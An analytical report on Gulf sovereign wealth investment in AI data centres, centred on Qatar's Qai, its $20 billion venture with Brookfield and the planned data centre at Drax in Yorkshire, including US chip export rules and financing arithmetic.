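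The November rule adds a restriction that could apply to Drax, depending on its customers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, in any country, that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it. A 100 MW data centre would hold tens of thousands of chips, so even a Chinese tenant using a small share of them would exceed the limit. BIS also expects data centres to check who owns their customers. Radiant's choice of customers at Drax would therefore matter far more than the source of the capital.

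Inside the Gulf, a company's access to advanced chips depends heavily on who owns it. The July rule moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, but only the Emirati government, certain American AI companies and approved local firms can receive advanced chips there without a licence. BIS approved two Emirati AI companies on the condition that they become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. One of them, G42, has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American investors, according to Hancock. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

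BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX to export chips and servers to the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The investment may have had nothing to do with BIS's promise, but MGX's reliance on this administration's goodwill is a weakness because the next administration could withdraw the privilege.

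For a Gulf fund, a data centre in a country like Britain has the advantage that nobody has to negotiate for the chips. Fewer countries now offer this advantage. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) reported that MGX was looking for data centres in the region in September. Two months later, BIS imposed licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt, but MGX would not qualify for the exemption on its own.

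### How large the Gulf share is

Gulf sovereign wealth funds were on course to invest $136 billion in 2026, according to a Global SWF forecast reported in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026). This figure covers every sector, so it is the most they could be investing in AI data centres. At the start of the year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of roughly $650 billion for 2026. Even if the Gulf funds invested only in data centres, their total would be about a fifth of that amount.

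The real share must be far smaller. If a quarter of the funds' money went into AI data centres, a lot for investors that also buy property, companies and infrastructure, the total would be $34 billion, or about 5 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend. MGX's earlier plan of up to $10 billion a year comes to 1.5 per cent. The share of estimated worldwide need is similar. Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture* cites McKinsey's 2025 projection that the world would have to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by 2030. Spread evenly over six years, that is almost $870 billion a year, and $34 billion would be 4 per cent of it.

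These percentages could be too high or too low. Some Gulf money goes to purchases such as Aligned, which add no capacity by themselves, and the technology companies' totals include warehouses and other non-AI spending. The forecast may also leave out spending by companies the funds own, such as Humain, and it excludes money borrowed by the funds' projects. If equity covered 30 per cent of project costs, as in the earlier example of a £2.5 billion data centre, $34 billion of Gulf equity would support projects worth $113 billion.

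The large technology companies can also pay for much of their construction out of profits. Independent developers cannot, and Gulf investors matter most to them. A project like Drax, which has a grid connection but no rich customer yet, might not go ahead without Gulf money, though AI development as a whole would continue.

### War and the funds' foreign commitments

Gulf funds appear to have kept investing abroad in 2026, although the war with Iran gave them good reason to keep their money at home. They made 108 deals worth $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, a record for that period. Nearly half of the money went to the United States, followed by China and Britain, according to *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?* (Belbagi, 2026). Belbagi describes the sum as invested, but Khan's *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half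 investments* (2026) describes it as committed, so the funds may not have paid out all of it by then.

Large deals also take months to complete, so the record first half may reflect decisions made before the war. MGX and its partners, for example, announced the Aligned purchase in October 2025 and closed it in July 2026. The full-year forecast is more informative, because the funds would have to invest $82 billion in the second half to reach it, 50% more than in the first. By early October, Mubadala alone had invested $26.2 billion.

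The strain is clearer in how the Gulf states finance their own AI companies. PIF has told the companies it owns to rely less on the state, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock. Humain is preparing to list on the stock market, aiming for 2029, and wants to raise $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres. Davis warned that a listing then would bring in public shareholders before Humain had done most of its spending. G42 is also seeking outside money, though access to chips is a separate reason for it to do so.

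Several analysts expected the pressure to grow. In September, Ahmed's *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (2026) reported that renewed fighting was holding back efforts by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to earn more outside oil and expand their global reach. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) describes a growing domestic role for the funds. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) argues that the war is draining the reserves meant to pay for a future without oil and hastening that future by giving the rest of the world a reason to electrify faster. On that view, the funds need more foreign income but have less money to invest in earning it.

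The regional totals may overstate Qatar's ability to invest. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil by pipeline to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, and higher prices make up for part of what they cannot ship. Qatar has no such route for its liquefied gas. Abu Dhabi's funds can therefore keep the Gulf total high even while Qatar has to be more careful. QIA was still investing in October, but the later phases at Drax would need Qatari money for years after that.

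### Patience, dependence and overbuilding

Supporters of Gulf capital can point out that the funds kept investing through a nearby war in 2026, and that a Saudi state-owned company began work on a 100 MW data centre that year before it had announced an anchor customer. Few private funds would have done either, and QIA was similarly patient at Canary Wharf. Britain has more proposed data centres than investors willing to fund their uncertain early years, so patient capital is useful there.

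The argument about dependence is weaker for data centres that have been built than for those still planned. Once a data centre stands in Yorkshire, its owners cannot move it to Doha, and if they need cash they can sell it. A planned one is much easier to abandon. A region or power company that has based its plans on a campus of more than 1 GW depends on the investor's willingness to keep paying, which may depend on gas exports through a single strait. PIF's instructions to its companies show that a state can withdraw support from a project for reasons unconnected with it.

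MGX's investments are also less diversified than they may look, because it owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as well as data centres of the sort that such companies rent. Both kinds of investment gain if demand for AI keeps rising, but if demand falls short, the developers' shares would drop just as they cut back on renting. QIA's holdings in AI developers could expose it to the same risk.

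The more serious charge is overbuilding. A state that wants influence, chips and a new industry may build more than customers will pay for, and its money can keep a weak project going after private investors would have stopped it. Saudi Arabia is the clearest cause for concern, because Humain has a target of more than 6 GW and its announced customers want much less. In November 2025 it announced a data centre of about 500 MW for the AI developer xAI, and its two customer deals in October 2026 were for no more than 50 MW each. The estimates used to justify such targets often come from people with a financial interest in the construction. For example, Brookfield earns fees for investing in AI infrastructure, and it estimates that the world will need $7 trillion of it over ten years.

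So far, the Gulf owners have built more cautiously than their announcements suggested. Humain started with 100 MW out of 1.5 GW at Oxagon and made the second 100 MW in Riyadh optional. Building in stages limits the damage if a forecast is wrong, and the plan for Drax is also staged. If the first phase there opened and stood half empty, Qai and Brookfield's clients would bear the first losses. Britain would also suffer a less visible loss, since the site would take up land and scarce grid capacity that another user could have had.

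## Qatar creates Qai and agrees a $20 billion venture with Brookfield, 2025

QIA had invested in data centres for about ten years before Qatar had a company to build and run them. QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, told the Qatar Economic Forum in May 2025 that the fund had hesitated at first, then spent heavily after a couple of years, and that those early investments had become very valuable (Gulf Times, 2025). Qatar launched Qai in December 2025, and a day later Qai and Brookfield announced their $20 billion venture. Qai could draw on its parent's experience as an investor, but it had not built or run anything itself.

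### QIA buys into AI

Until then, most of QIA's publicised AI investments had been minority stakes in American companies. QIA joined a funding round for Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026). A month later it added to its stake in Databricks, whose software helps companies manage their data and build AI. In September 2025 it took part in another xAI round, agreed a data centre venture with the New York asset manager Blue Owl and made its first investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It bought more of Anthropic twice in 2026.

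| Date | Company | Size of the whole deal | QIA's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Databricks | $10bn of equity and $5.25bn of credit | $500m during 2025 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | Undisclosed |
| September 2025 | xAI | $10bn | Undisclosed |
| September 2025 | Blue Owl venture | Over $3bn of data centres | About $1bn |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | Undisclosed |
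| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | Undisclosed |

Qatar Investment Authority's *Databricks secures follow-on investment from QIA as part of Series J* (2025) describes a $15 billion round. Investors bought $10 billion of shares, and banks provided the rest as a credit facility, nearly half of which Databricks had not yet drawn. Al-Sowaidi said QIA put $500 million into the company that year, about one-thirtieth of the round's total.

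Anthropic has probably been QIA's most profitable AI investment. The company was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, according to Qatar Investment Authority's *QIA participates in Anthropic’s Series F $13 billion fundraise* (2025), and at $965 billion in its May 2026 round, Darasha reported for the news site Zawya. The valuation rose about fivefold, but the share price rose less because both valuations include the new money raised in each round. QIA also bought in three consecutive rounds, according to Qatar Investment Authority's *QIA Increases Investment in Anthropic Through $65 Billion Series H Financing* (2026), so it will have paid the higher prices for part of its stake. Anthropic had not drawn on Middle Eastern sovereign wealth before it accepted Qatar's money, having ignored it as a source of capital, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund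 Deeper Into AI* (2025).

AI developers are also among the largest renters of data centres, so these stakes might help Qai find tenants. QIA could suggest that Anthropic rent space in a data centre that Qai part-owns. But a minority shareholder cannot make a company sign a lease, and the other shareholders would object if Anthropic paid too much for one.

The Blue Owl venture is the closest precedent for the one with Brookfield. Qatar Investment Authority (2025) announced on 25 September that it and Blue Owl would create a platform to supply computing to hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud services. The platform was to start with data centres worth more than $3 billion. QIA committed about $1 billion of new equity, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025), or roughly a third of that value. Blue Owl was already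 an established data centre owner, with investments in 104 sites. QIA mainly had to supply money, whereas Qai also has to help build and run new data centres in the venture with Brookfield.

### A national AI company

The Qatari government launched Qai on 8 December 2025, the day before the World Summit AI conference opened in Doha. Its official purpose was to diversify Qatar's economy and make it more knowledge-based (Qatar News Agency, *Qatar Launches National AI Firm to Advance Digital Transformation*, 2025). Qatar also had to catch up with its neighbours. In November, the US government had approved the sale of tens of thousands of advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Kamel, *Qatar establishes AI company as Gulf positions itself as tech hub*, 2025).

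Qai's mandate is to invest in infrastructure and to give organisations access to powerful computing and the tools to run AI systems on it. Qai's chairman, Abdulla Al-Misnad, said the intended users ranged from individuals and start-ups to major companies, in Qatar News Agency's *Qai Chairman to QNA* (2025). He also wanted Qai to turn technologies developed in Qatar into products that could spread widely.

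A company with those duties is partly an investor and partly a tool of industrial policy, and the two roles can conflict. In February 2026 QIA began offering start-ups subsidised computing from Qai to attract founders and engineers to Doha, according to *Qatar offers AI compute to lure startups* (Sergie, 2026). The subsidy may be good for Qatar, but if Qai pays for it, its chips will earn less. Qai has no such reason to accept low returns in Yorkshire, so it will presumably expect a commercial return on its British investment.

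Al-Misnad heads the executive office of Qatar's prime minister and sits on QIA's advisory board, according to Middle East AI News. Qai is therefore unlikely to depart far from government policy. Neither the government nor the state news agency named a chief executive at the launch. Ten months later, Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) identified Saad Sabah al-Kuwari as chief operating officer.

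Much less is known about Qai's capital. The government did not specify how much QIA was investing in the company, Kamel reported. QIA's assets, $524 billion at the time, do not show how much Qai can spend. A parent company normally has to pay a subsidiary's debts only if it has guaranteed them. A bank lending to Qai, or a tenant relying on it to finish a building, would want to know whether QIA had given such a guarantee.

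### Brookfield's AI fund

Brookfield had launched BAIIF, the fund through which it plans to invest in the venture, three weeks earlier. On 19 November 2025 it announced that it was seeking $10 billion in equity commitments and had already secured $5 billion, according to insideHPC's *Brookfield Partners with NVIDIA on $100B AI Infrastructure Program* (2025). Weil, the law firm that advised Brookfield, called this the fund's initial closing, which is when the first investors sign up and the fund can normally start to invest. CRE Daily's headline, *Brookfield Raises $10B for AI Infrastructure Fund with Nvidia and KIA*, incorrectly presented the target as money already raised.

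The founding investors included Brookfield, the chip designer Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority. None of them published its share of the $5 billion. BAIIF plans to build its AI data centres mainly to an Nvidia design, according to Brookfield's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed*, so some of the money Nvidia invests could come back to it as payment for chips. Nvidia can therefore profit from projects that earn little for the other investors, so its investment is weaker evidence of expected returns than an ordinary investor's would be.

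Kuwait's fund does not sell chips and depends on the returns. Its investment also means that both partners could bring Gulf state money to the joint venture, with Qatar's coming through Qai and some of Kuwait's through BAIIF. Brookfield's share of a project, whatever its size, is therefore not necessarily private money.

Sikander Rashid, who runs Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, explained why BAIIF is a separate fund in ION Analytics' *Brookfield’s wide-ranging AI infrastructure strategy*. AI projects are so large that a few could dominate an ordinary infrastructure fund and leave its investors overexposed to one industry. BAIIF can invest in data centres and the chips inside them, dedicated power supplies, and related businesses such as chip manufacturing. It is to prioritise projects with creditworthy customers and contracted income, though the first phase at Drax had neither when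 the partners announced it.

Brookfield plans to combine $10 billion of equity with money from lenders and co-investors, who invest directly in particular projects alongside the fund, to finance up to $100 billion of assets. The table illustrates how much co-investors would have to provide if BAIIF reached its target and spent all of it on the programme.

| Share of the $100bn borrowed | Debt | BAIIF | Co-investors |
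|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90bn | $10bn | None |
| 80% | $80bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 70% | $70bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| 50% | $50bn | $10bn | $40bn |

Borrowing 90 per cent would be reckless for assets that include chips, since a 10 per cent fall in their value would wipe out the owners' equity. If 70 per cent were borrowed, co-investors would have to put in twice as much as the fund. Brookfield's $100 billion therefore depends heavily on partners such as Qai, whose money Brookfield presumably counts towards the total. The joint announcement in December describes the Qatari partnership as a "cornerstone" of the programme, and $20 billion would be a fifth of the $100 billion.

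The plan also depends on banks. The Real Deal (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that most of the capital would go into new construction, which earns nothing until it opens. The Dutch bank NIBC, a large lender to digital infrastructure, said it would not currently finance a big AI data centre whose only anchor customer was a neocloud, a company that buys AI chips and rents out computing. Neoclouds have short credit histories, and those with credit ratings tend to have poor ones.

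Rashid answered that a weaker customer often has the support of a stronger company, and that the contract matters most. He looks for long "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. But a company can support a customer without being obliged to pay its bills. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in the neocloud CoreWeave, and a shareholder does not have to pay a company's rent. A lender would need a signed guarantee from the stronger company.

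It is unclear how much BAIIF has raised since its launch. Commercial Observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Raises Record $77B in Q2* (2026) reported in August that Brookfield had secured $5 billion in commitments for the fund. If that was new money, BAIIF had reached its target. If it was the same $5 billion as in November 2025, the fund was still only halfway to its target nine months later. The article lists the sum among Brookfield's fundraising for the quarter, which slightly favours new money, but the match with the earlier figure leaves this in doubt.

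### The terms of 9 December 2025

Brookfield and Qai announced "a strategic partnership to establish" a joint venture. That wording implies the partners still had to set it up, though some reports treated it as already formed. Given the venture's $20 billion size, they had evidently been talking for some time. Middle East AI News reported that QIA's chairman had recently met Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, in the United States. QIA already knew Brookfield well as its co-owner at Canary Wharf, and probably led at least the early discussions.

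Both partners agreed to contribute capital and operating expertise. Brookfield had extensive operating experience, with more than $100 billion already invested in digital infrastructure and clean power, although Flatt called the venture its first AI infrastructure investment in the Middle East. Qai had been announced only a day earlier, and its most useful contribution besides money was probably its access to the Qatari government. That access matters a great deal for a project in Doha but would hardly help one in Yorkshire.

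The promise of capital and expertise is also tied to Qatar, as it concerns investment in "AI infrastructure in Qatar", including "fully integrated AI facilities". The main project was to be an "Integrated Compute center" that would give the region more access to powerful computing. The partners did not define the term, but it most likely means a data centre with its own chips and services, rather than a building that a tenant has to equip.

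The announcement does not mention the American chips that such a centre would need, or the US export licences for them. This may have been ordinary discretion, since companies seldom discuss an application before a government has decided it. The need for licences meant that the most firmly worded part of the plan depended on the US government's decision.

The Qatari government was to give "strategic support" for investment in the skills and supply chains that AI infrastructure needs. This is much weaker than a promise of cheap electricity, free land or a guaranteed customer, any of which would have done more to help a data centre get financing. NIBC compared AI infrastructure to offshore wind, where the largest financings became possible only after governments took on some of the early risk. Qatar takes on such risk mainly through Qai's own capital. There has been some progress on skills,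 with Hamad Bin Khalifa University agreeing in February 2026 to work with Qai on research and training.

The partners said only that they would "explore opportunities" to develop and build AI infrastructure in selected countries outside Qatar. They did not name Britain or any other country, and they did not commit to building anything abroad. The Drax project came from this part of the announcement, which was the weakest, but eleven months later The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) described it as "a major initiative" under the venture.

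Brookfield had by then made similar announcements with European governments. It pledged €20 billion for AI infrastructure in France early in 2025, later raising this to €30 billion, and planned to invest about $10 billion in Sweden, according to ION Analytics. The French plan includes a data centre at Escaudain, on a site that the state had set aside and Brookfield won in a competition. Qatar's role is different because a state-owned company is to invest as well as host.

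Brookfield's contribution was also a plan. In the announcement, Brookfield and its partners "plan to invest" through BAIIF, but no amount is given. The announcement ends with a legal notice that forward-looking statements, including those about the partnership's expected effects, may turn out to be wrong. This is not a sign of doubt, because American-listed companies attach such notices to almost everything.

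### What the partners left out

The announcement gives only one sum of money. It does not give the partners' ownership shares, how much they would borrow, where and when they would build, or who the customers would be. Later statements gave some of these details, mainly for Drax.

| Question | December 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner's share | Not stated | Still undisclosed |
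| Split between equity and debt | Not stated | Still undisclosed |
| Sites | One centre somewhere in Qatar | Drax named as a site abroad |
| Timetable | None | Early 2028 as the target for Drax's first phase |
| Customers | None | None signed for Drax |

The venture's financial details have gone undisclosed the longest. In October 2026, when Brookfield announced an office in Doha, a Bloomberg report in La República, *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026), still gave the original $20 billion figure. That same week, a Taiwanese summary of agency reports, *Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局* (簡, 2026), listed specific projects, spending, financing structure and timetable as details to watch for. A week later, Drax announced a project and a target date. MEED reported that the venture would provide the capital, but the partners did not publish how they would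 split it.

There are legitimate reasons for leaving these details out. Partners often settle the debt for each project separately, because a data centre let to Microsoft can support far more borrowing than an empty one. They might also want to keep a landowner or chip supplier from knowing how much cash they have. Those reasons are weaker for the ownership split, because a supplier would learn very little from it, while the public in both countries would learn a good deal, including whether Qatar controls the venture.

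Qai's first computing service in Qatar is more modest than the centre the partners described. In October 2026 Qai was installing chips in a data centre owned by MEEZA, a Qatari company that will also run and monitor the equipment. Al-Kuwari said MEEZA had enabled Qai to install "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", Gulf Times reported. The building evidently limited the choice of chips. Newer chips draw more power and need more cooling than many older data centres can supply, which is a good reason to build a new centre. Renting space in the meantime was sensible because it let Qai start serving customers years sooner.

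### How much of the $20 billion might be Qatar's

The $20 billion figure is a poor guide to how much Qatar will pay. For example, if the venture borrowed 70 per cent of it, the owners would provide the other $6 billion, and Qai would pay $3 billion as an equal partner. If the venture borrowed only half, the owners would provide $10 billion and Qai would pay $5 billion. The announcement doesn't require equal shares, so the possible range is wider.

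| Share borrowed | Total equity | Qai's payment if it owns 25% | If it owns 50% | If it owns 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $6bn | $1.5bn | $3bn | $4.5bn |
| 50% | $10bn | $2.5bn | $5bn | $7.5bn |

The highest payment in the table is five times the lowest, yet all of them are consistent with the $20 billion headline figure. QIA's deal with Blue Owl is of limited help in choosing between them, because Blue Owl's platform was to start with a group of data centres, which are easier to borrow against than planned ones. If Qai put in a third of the total, as QIA did in that deal, it would pay about $6.7 billion.

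An equal share would cost BAIIF $3 billion in the first case and $5 billion in the second, or 30 and 50 per cent of the fund's target. Brookfield set up BAIIF so that AI projects would not take up too much of any one fund, so it is unlikely to want a single venture to take up half of this one. It would more likely borrow heavily, bring in co-investors (the announcement refers to "Brookfield and its partners") or let Qai own more than half. It could also build much less than $20 billion worth.

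By the same arithmetic, if Qatar were an equal partner at Drax, it would pay £375 million towards the £2.5 billion first phase with 70 per cent debt, or £625 million with 50 per cent. On these assumptions, most of the money would come from banks and Brookfield's clients, and calling the full £2.5 billion Qatari investment would overstate Qatar's part by a factor of four to seven. But the owners would have to pay for nearly all of the early work themselves, so Qatar's share of the spending could be highest when the project is least certain.

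The full $20 billion would pay for just under 600 MW of data centre capacity, including chips, at the cost per megawatt that Brookfield estimated for Drax's first phase. That is less than a third of what Humain wants to have in Saudi Arabia by 2030. If Qatar's centre and several foreign sites share the money, each will have to be fairly small or find other investors.

QIA could afford any of the payments in the table. The largest, $7.5 billion, is about 1.3 per cent of its estimated $580 billion of assets, and it would pay in instalments over several years. It has promised much more elsewhere, including $500 billion of investment in the United States over a decade. Al-Sowaidi said in May 2025 that much of the additional income expected from Qatar's growing gas exports would go into a fund for future generations, and that most new investment would go to America. In March 2026 an attack on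 the port of Ras Laffan knocked out about 17 per cent of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas, according to 簡, who estimated the losses at $20 billion and the repair time at three years.

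## The venture's first year, December 2025 to December 2026

In the twelve months after they announced their joint venture, Brookfield and Qai publicly named only one project for it, the data centre at Drax. Both partners were also active in AI infrastructure outside the venture, and reports of that activity often mention the $20 billion as background. La República, for instance, presented Brookfield's new office in Doha as building on the partnership with Qai, although the office is Brookfield's own. The table sorts the year's projects by owner.

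| Owner | Project | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The joint venture | Data centre at Drax | Announced, with conditions |
| The joint venture | Compute centre in Qatar | Promised, no site published |
| Qai alone | Processors in a data centre run by MEEZA, a Qatari company | Agreed in October |
| Qai alone | Research with Hamad Bin Khalifa University | Agreed in February |
| Brookfield and other investors | Radiant | In business |
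| Brookfield alone | Doha office | Announced in October |
| Brookfield, with American energy companies | Campus at Paducah, Kentucky | Completion expected in 2031 |
| NAVER, a South Korean internet company, with Brookfield as a planned investor | Data centre at Sejong, South Korea | Expansion planned by 2028 |
| QIA and Brookfield Corporation | Memorandum on critical industries | Signed in November |

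### The centre promised for Qatar

The compute centre in Qatar was the firmest promise in the December 2025 announcement (Qatar Investment Authority, *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). A year later, the partners had not published the centre's site, size, chips or start date.

The 500 MW figure that has circulated for the centre's size is a mistake. A sub-heading in IBTimes UK's *Qatar AI Push Relies on Low-Cost Electricity as Long-Term Economic Risks Mount* says that Qatar plans to reach 500 MW by 2029 through Qai. The number in the article comes from Jonathan Atkin, an analyst at the bank RBC, who said only that 500 MW by 2029 would be a significant milestone for the country. Stephen Beard of the property consultancy Knight Frank was more optimistic. Like Atkin, he was not describing a plan of Qai's, but he thought Qatar could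 reach 1.5 to 2 GW by the end of the decade if it kept energy cheap and built faster.

The 500 MW figure is still useful for testing what the venture could afford. A centre of that size would cost about $17 billion including chips, at the cost per megawatt that Brookfield estimated for the first phase at Drax. That would leave $3 billion of the venture's $20 billion for projects abroad, less than the first phase at Drax would cost. Without chips, the same centre might cost $5 billion, based on the price of Humain's data centre in Riyadh. To build a centre of that size in Qatar and also invest in Britain, the venture will have to either find customers who bring their own chips or raise more money.

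The partners might not have settled on a design, for good reasons. American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Qatar, and a developer can hardly specify a building's power and cooling before it knows which chips it will be allowed to install. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst quoted by IBTimes UK, says the US government wants to know where every chip is, who is using it and which networks it connects to. Qai would have to accept detailed reporting and inspections, as its neighbours have. The war and the fall in Qatar's gas exports added another difficulty.

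The climate is a smaller obstacle. IBTimes UK cites figures from the bank Emirates NBD for power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. The average is 1.79 in the Middle East and 1.56 worldwide, and most of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers goes on cooling. Electricity in Qatar has to be about 13 per cent cheaper to offset the difference, which a gas exporter can manage easily, and a new centre should waste less than the regional average.

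The partners are unlikely to have started building without anyone noticing. Data centres in Qatar are small enough that even modest ones make the news. MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026) reported that the data centre company Syntys began work on a 20 MW site in November 2026. A venture centre the size of Drax's first phase would be five times as large. It would need a builder, a substation and many imported chips, and the partners would have good reason to publicise it.

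Qatar's AI plans do not all depend on Qai. In August 2026 the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo announced a multi-billion-dollar computing platform with Nvidia and the Finnish network company Nokia, aimed at customers in Southeast Asia (Hancock, 2026, *Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). If Ooredoo delivers it, Qatar could become a sizeable supplier of computing even if the venture's centre is late.

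### Qai's processors at MEEZA

Qai's agreement with MEEZA in October 2026 is the closest Qai has come to a working AI data centre. Gulf Times reported that the intended customers are companies that want their data to stay in Qatar under Qatari law. Qai and MEEZA described the chips as the latest generation but did not say which model or how many. Brookfield had no announced role in the deal, so the project counts as Qai's own.

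The agreement looks like a first step that Qai took while the larger centre was still only planned. Gulf Times describes it as supporting an "initial deployment", which implies that Qai expects to install more. The agreement also differs in purpose from the venture's centre, which was meant to serve the region. A promise that data will remain under Qatari law appeals mostly to companies in Qatar, since a bank in Riyadh, for example, might well prefer to keep its data under Saudi law.

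Qai's installation is also almost certainly smaller than the first phase at Drax. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* reported on 2 December that MEEZA had leased 3.6 MW to a global cloud company. If Qai's installation were that large, it would still be less than 4 per cent of the size of Drax's first phase.

But renting space could become a substitute for the joint venture's project in Qatar instead of a first step towards it. MEEZA is expanding. In September it hired a contractor to build a new AI-ready data centre for more than 500 million riyals (about $137 million), according to a company announcement in Gulf Times. At the Riyadh price of $10 million per megawatt, that would buy around 14 MW. Qai could rent more space as demand grew and never need Brookfield's money at home. This might be cheaper for a country of Qatar's size,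 since nobody would have to fill a very large building. But Qatar would then have given up on becoming a regional hub, which was the venture's stated purpose.

The deal is giving Qai experience it lacked in December 2025 of choosing, running and selling time on AI chips, though MEEZA is doing much of the technical work. If the chips are as advanced as the companies suggest, their supplier presumably also obtained an American licence to send them to Qatar, which Qai lacked in December 2025 too. That would be encouraging for the larger centre, although a licence for a small installation is much easier to get than one for tens of thousands of chips.

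MEEZA's lease to the cloud company also shows the safer side of this business. MEEZA already has the building, and its tenant is among the world's fastest-growing cloud companies. The lease is worth 444 million riyals (about $122 million), or $34 million per megawatt. That is the rent the customer has agreed to pay over the length of the lease, so it is not comparable with Brookfield's estimate of about $34 million per megawatt for the first phase at Drax, which is what the owners and their lenders would have to spend. MEEZA is again the landlord at Qai's own installation, where Qai, rather than MEEZA, will lose money if the chips stand idle.

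### Radiant

Radiant, which is to design the Drax data centre and find its customers, is about as old as Qai. Brookfield launched it in November 2025 together with BAIIF, its AI infrastructure fund, according to BeBeez. In February 2026 Brookfield merged Radiant with Ori Industries, a London company that rents out AI chips and writes software to manage them. Radiant contributed Brookfield's money and access to land with a power supply, while Ori contributed the product and most of the team. Ori's founder, Mahdi Yahya, became Radiant's president. Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026) describes Radiant as BAIIF's second seed investment, an asset a fund acquires at the start to show investors what it intends to buy.

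The merged company was valued at $1.3 billion, according to three people and a document cited in Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026). Ori's physical assets can account for very little of that. At the end of 2024 Ori had £42.5 million ($57 million) of assets after short-term liabilities, about 4 per cent of the valuation, and its debt had more than doubled in a year to £11.3 million. Brookfield put in new capital at the merger. The rest must reflect Ori's software, its growth since 2024 and what the investors expect Radiant to earn. Reuters could not establish how much of the valuation was for Ori.

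Radiant sells computing in two ways. It offers long contracts to governments, large companies and telecoms operators, and plans to build and run AI data centres for them to an Nvidia design. It also kept Ori's cloud service, where customers rent chips as they need them. EdgeIR's *Brookfield combines capital and compute in Radiant AI infrastructure play* lists other services, including tools for adapting an existing AI model to a customer's own data. According to PwC (2026), which advised Ori on the merger, Ori's customers also included large cloud companies, which rented groups of chips reserved for their own use.

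The long contracts matter most for Drax, because a lender will want several years of certain income. On-demand rental is much less useful as security for a loan, since customers can leave whenever a competitor cuts its prices. A government would be an ideal long-term customer. Reuters reported that Britain has set aside up to £2 billion of public money for computing and wants 20 times its present capacity by 2030. Radiant's British headquarters and software may help it compete for some of that money.

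Ori's cloud runs in more than 20 data centres worldwide, including some belonging to the operators Kao, EdgeConneX and Centersquare. Ori is a tenant in those buildings, much as Qai is at MEEZA. Radiant therefore inherited people who know how to install and maintain chips and sell computing time on them, which is relevant to finding customers in Yorkshire. Ori did not bring a record of building large data centres, so Radiant will have to rely on Brookfield's other businesses and on contractors to build them.

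There is no sign that Qai or any other Qatari investor owns any of Radiant, directly or indirectly. The known owners are Brookfield, through BAIIF, and Ori's former investors, who all exchanged their shares for shares in the merged company. Those investors include the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Nvidia have an indirect interest because both invested in BAIIF.

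This could put the two partners at odds over Drax. If Radiant charges the project for design, or keeps a margin on the computing it sells there, Qai would bear part of the cost as a co-owner of the venture but get none of Radiant's profit. Brookfield would be on both sides of the transaction. Investors often deal with this by giving the other partner a veto over such contracts or requiring an independent check on the price. Brookfield and Qai have not published any such arrangement.

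Radiant itself might also rent the data centre at Drax and sell the computing capacity to others. The building would formally have a tenant, but Radiant would be the kind of neocloud that NIBC was unwilling to rely on, and a bank would probably ask Brookfield for a guarantee.

### The Doha office and the November memorandum

Brookfield announced its Doha office on 25 October 2026, nine days before the Drax project. The Qatari newspaper Al-Sharq reported that the office would focus on Brookfield's credit business, including Oaktree, an American investment firm that specialises in lending. The office is not for building data centres. By then, Brookfield reportedly already managed about $20 billion of assets in the Gulf states, in property, infrastructure, credit and private companies. That is also the announced size of the venture with Qai, but the $20 billion in the Gulf consists of existing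 investments.

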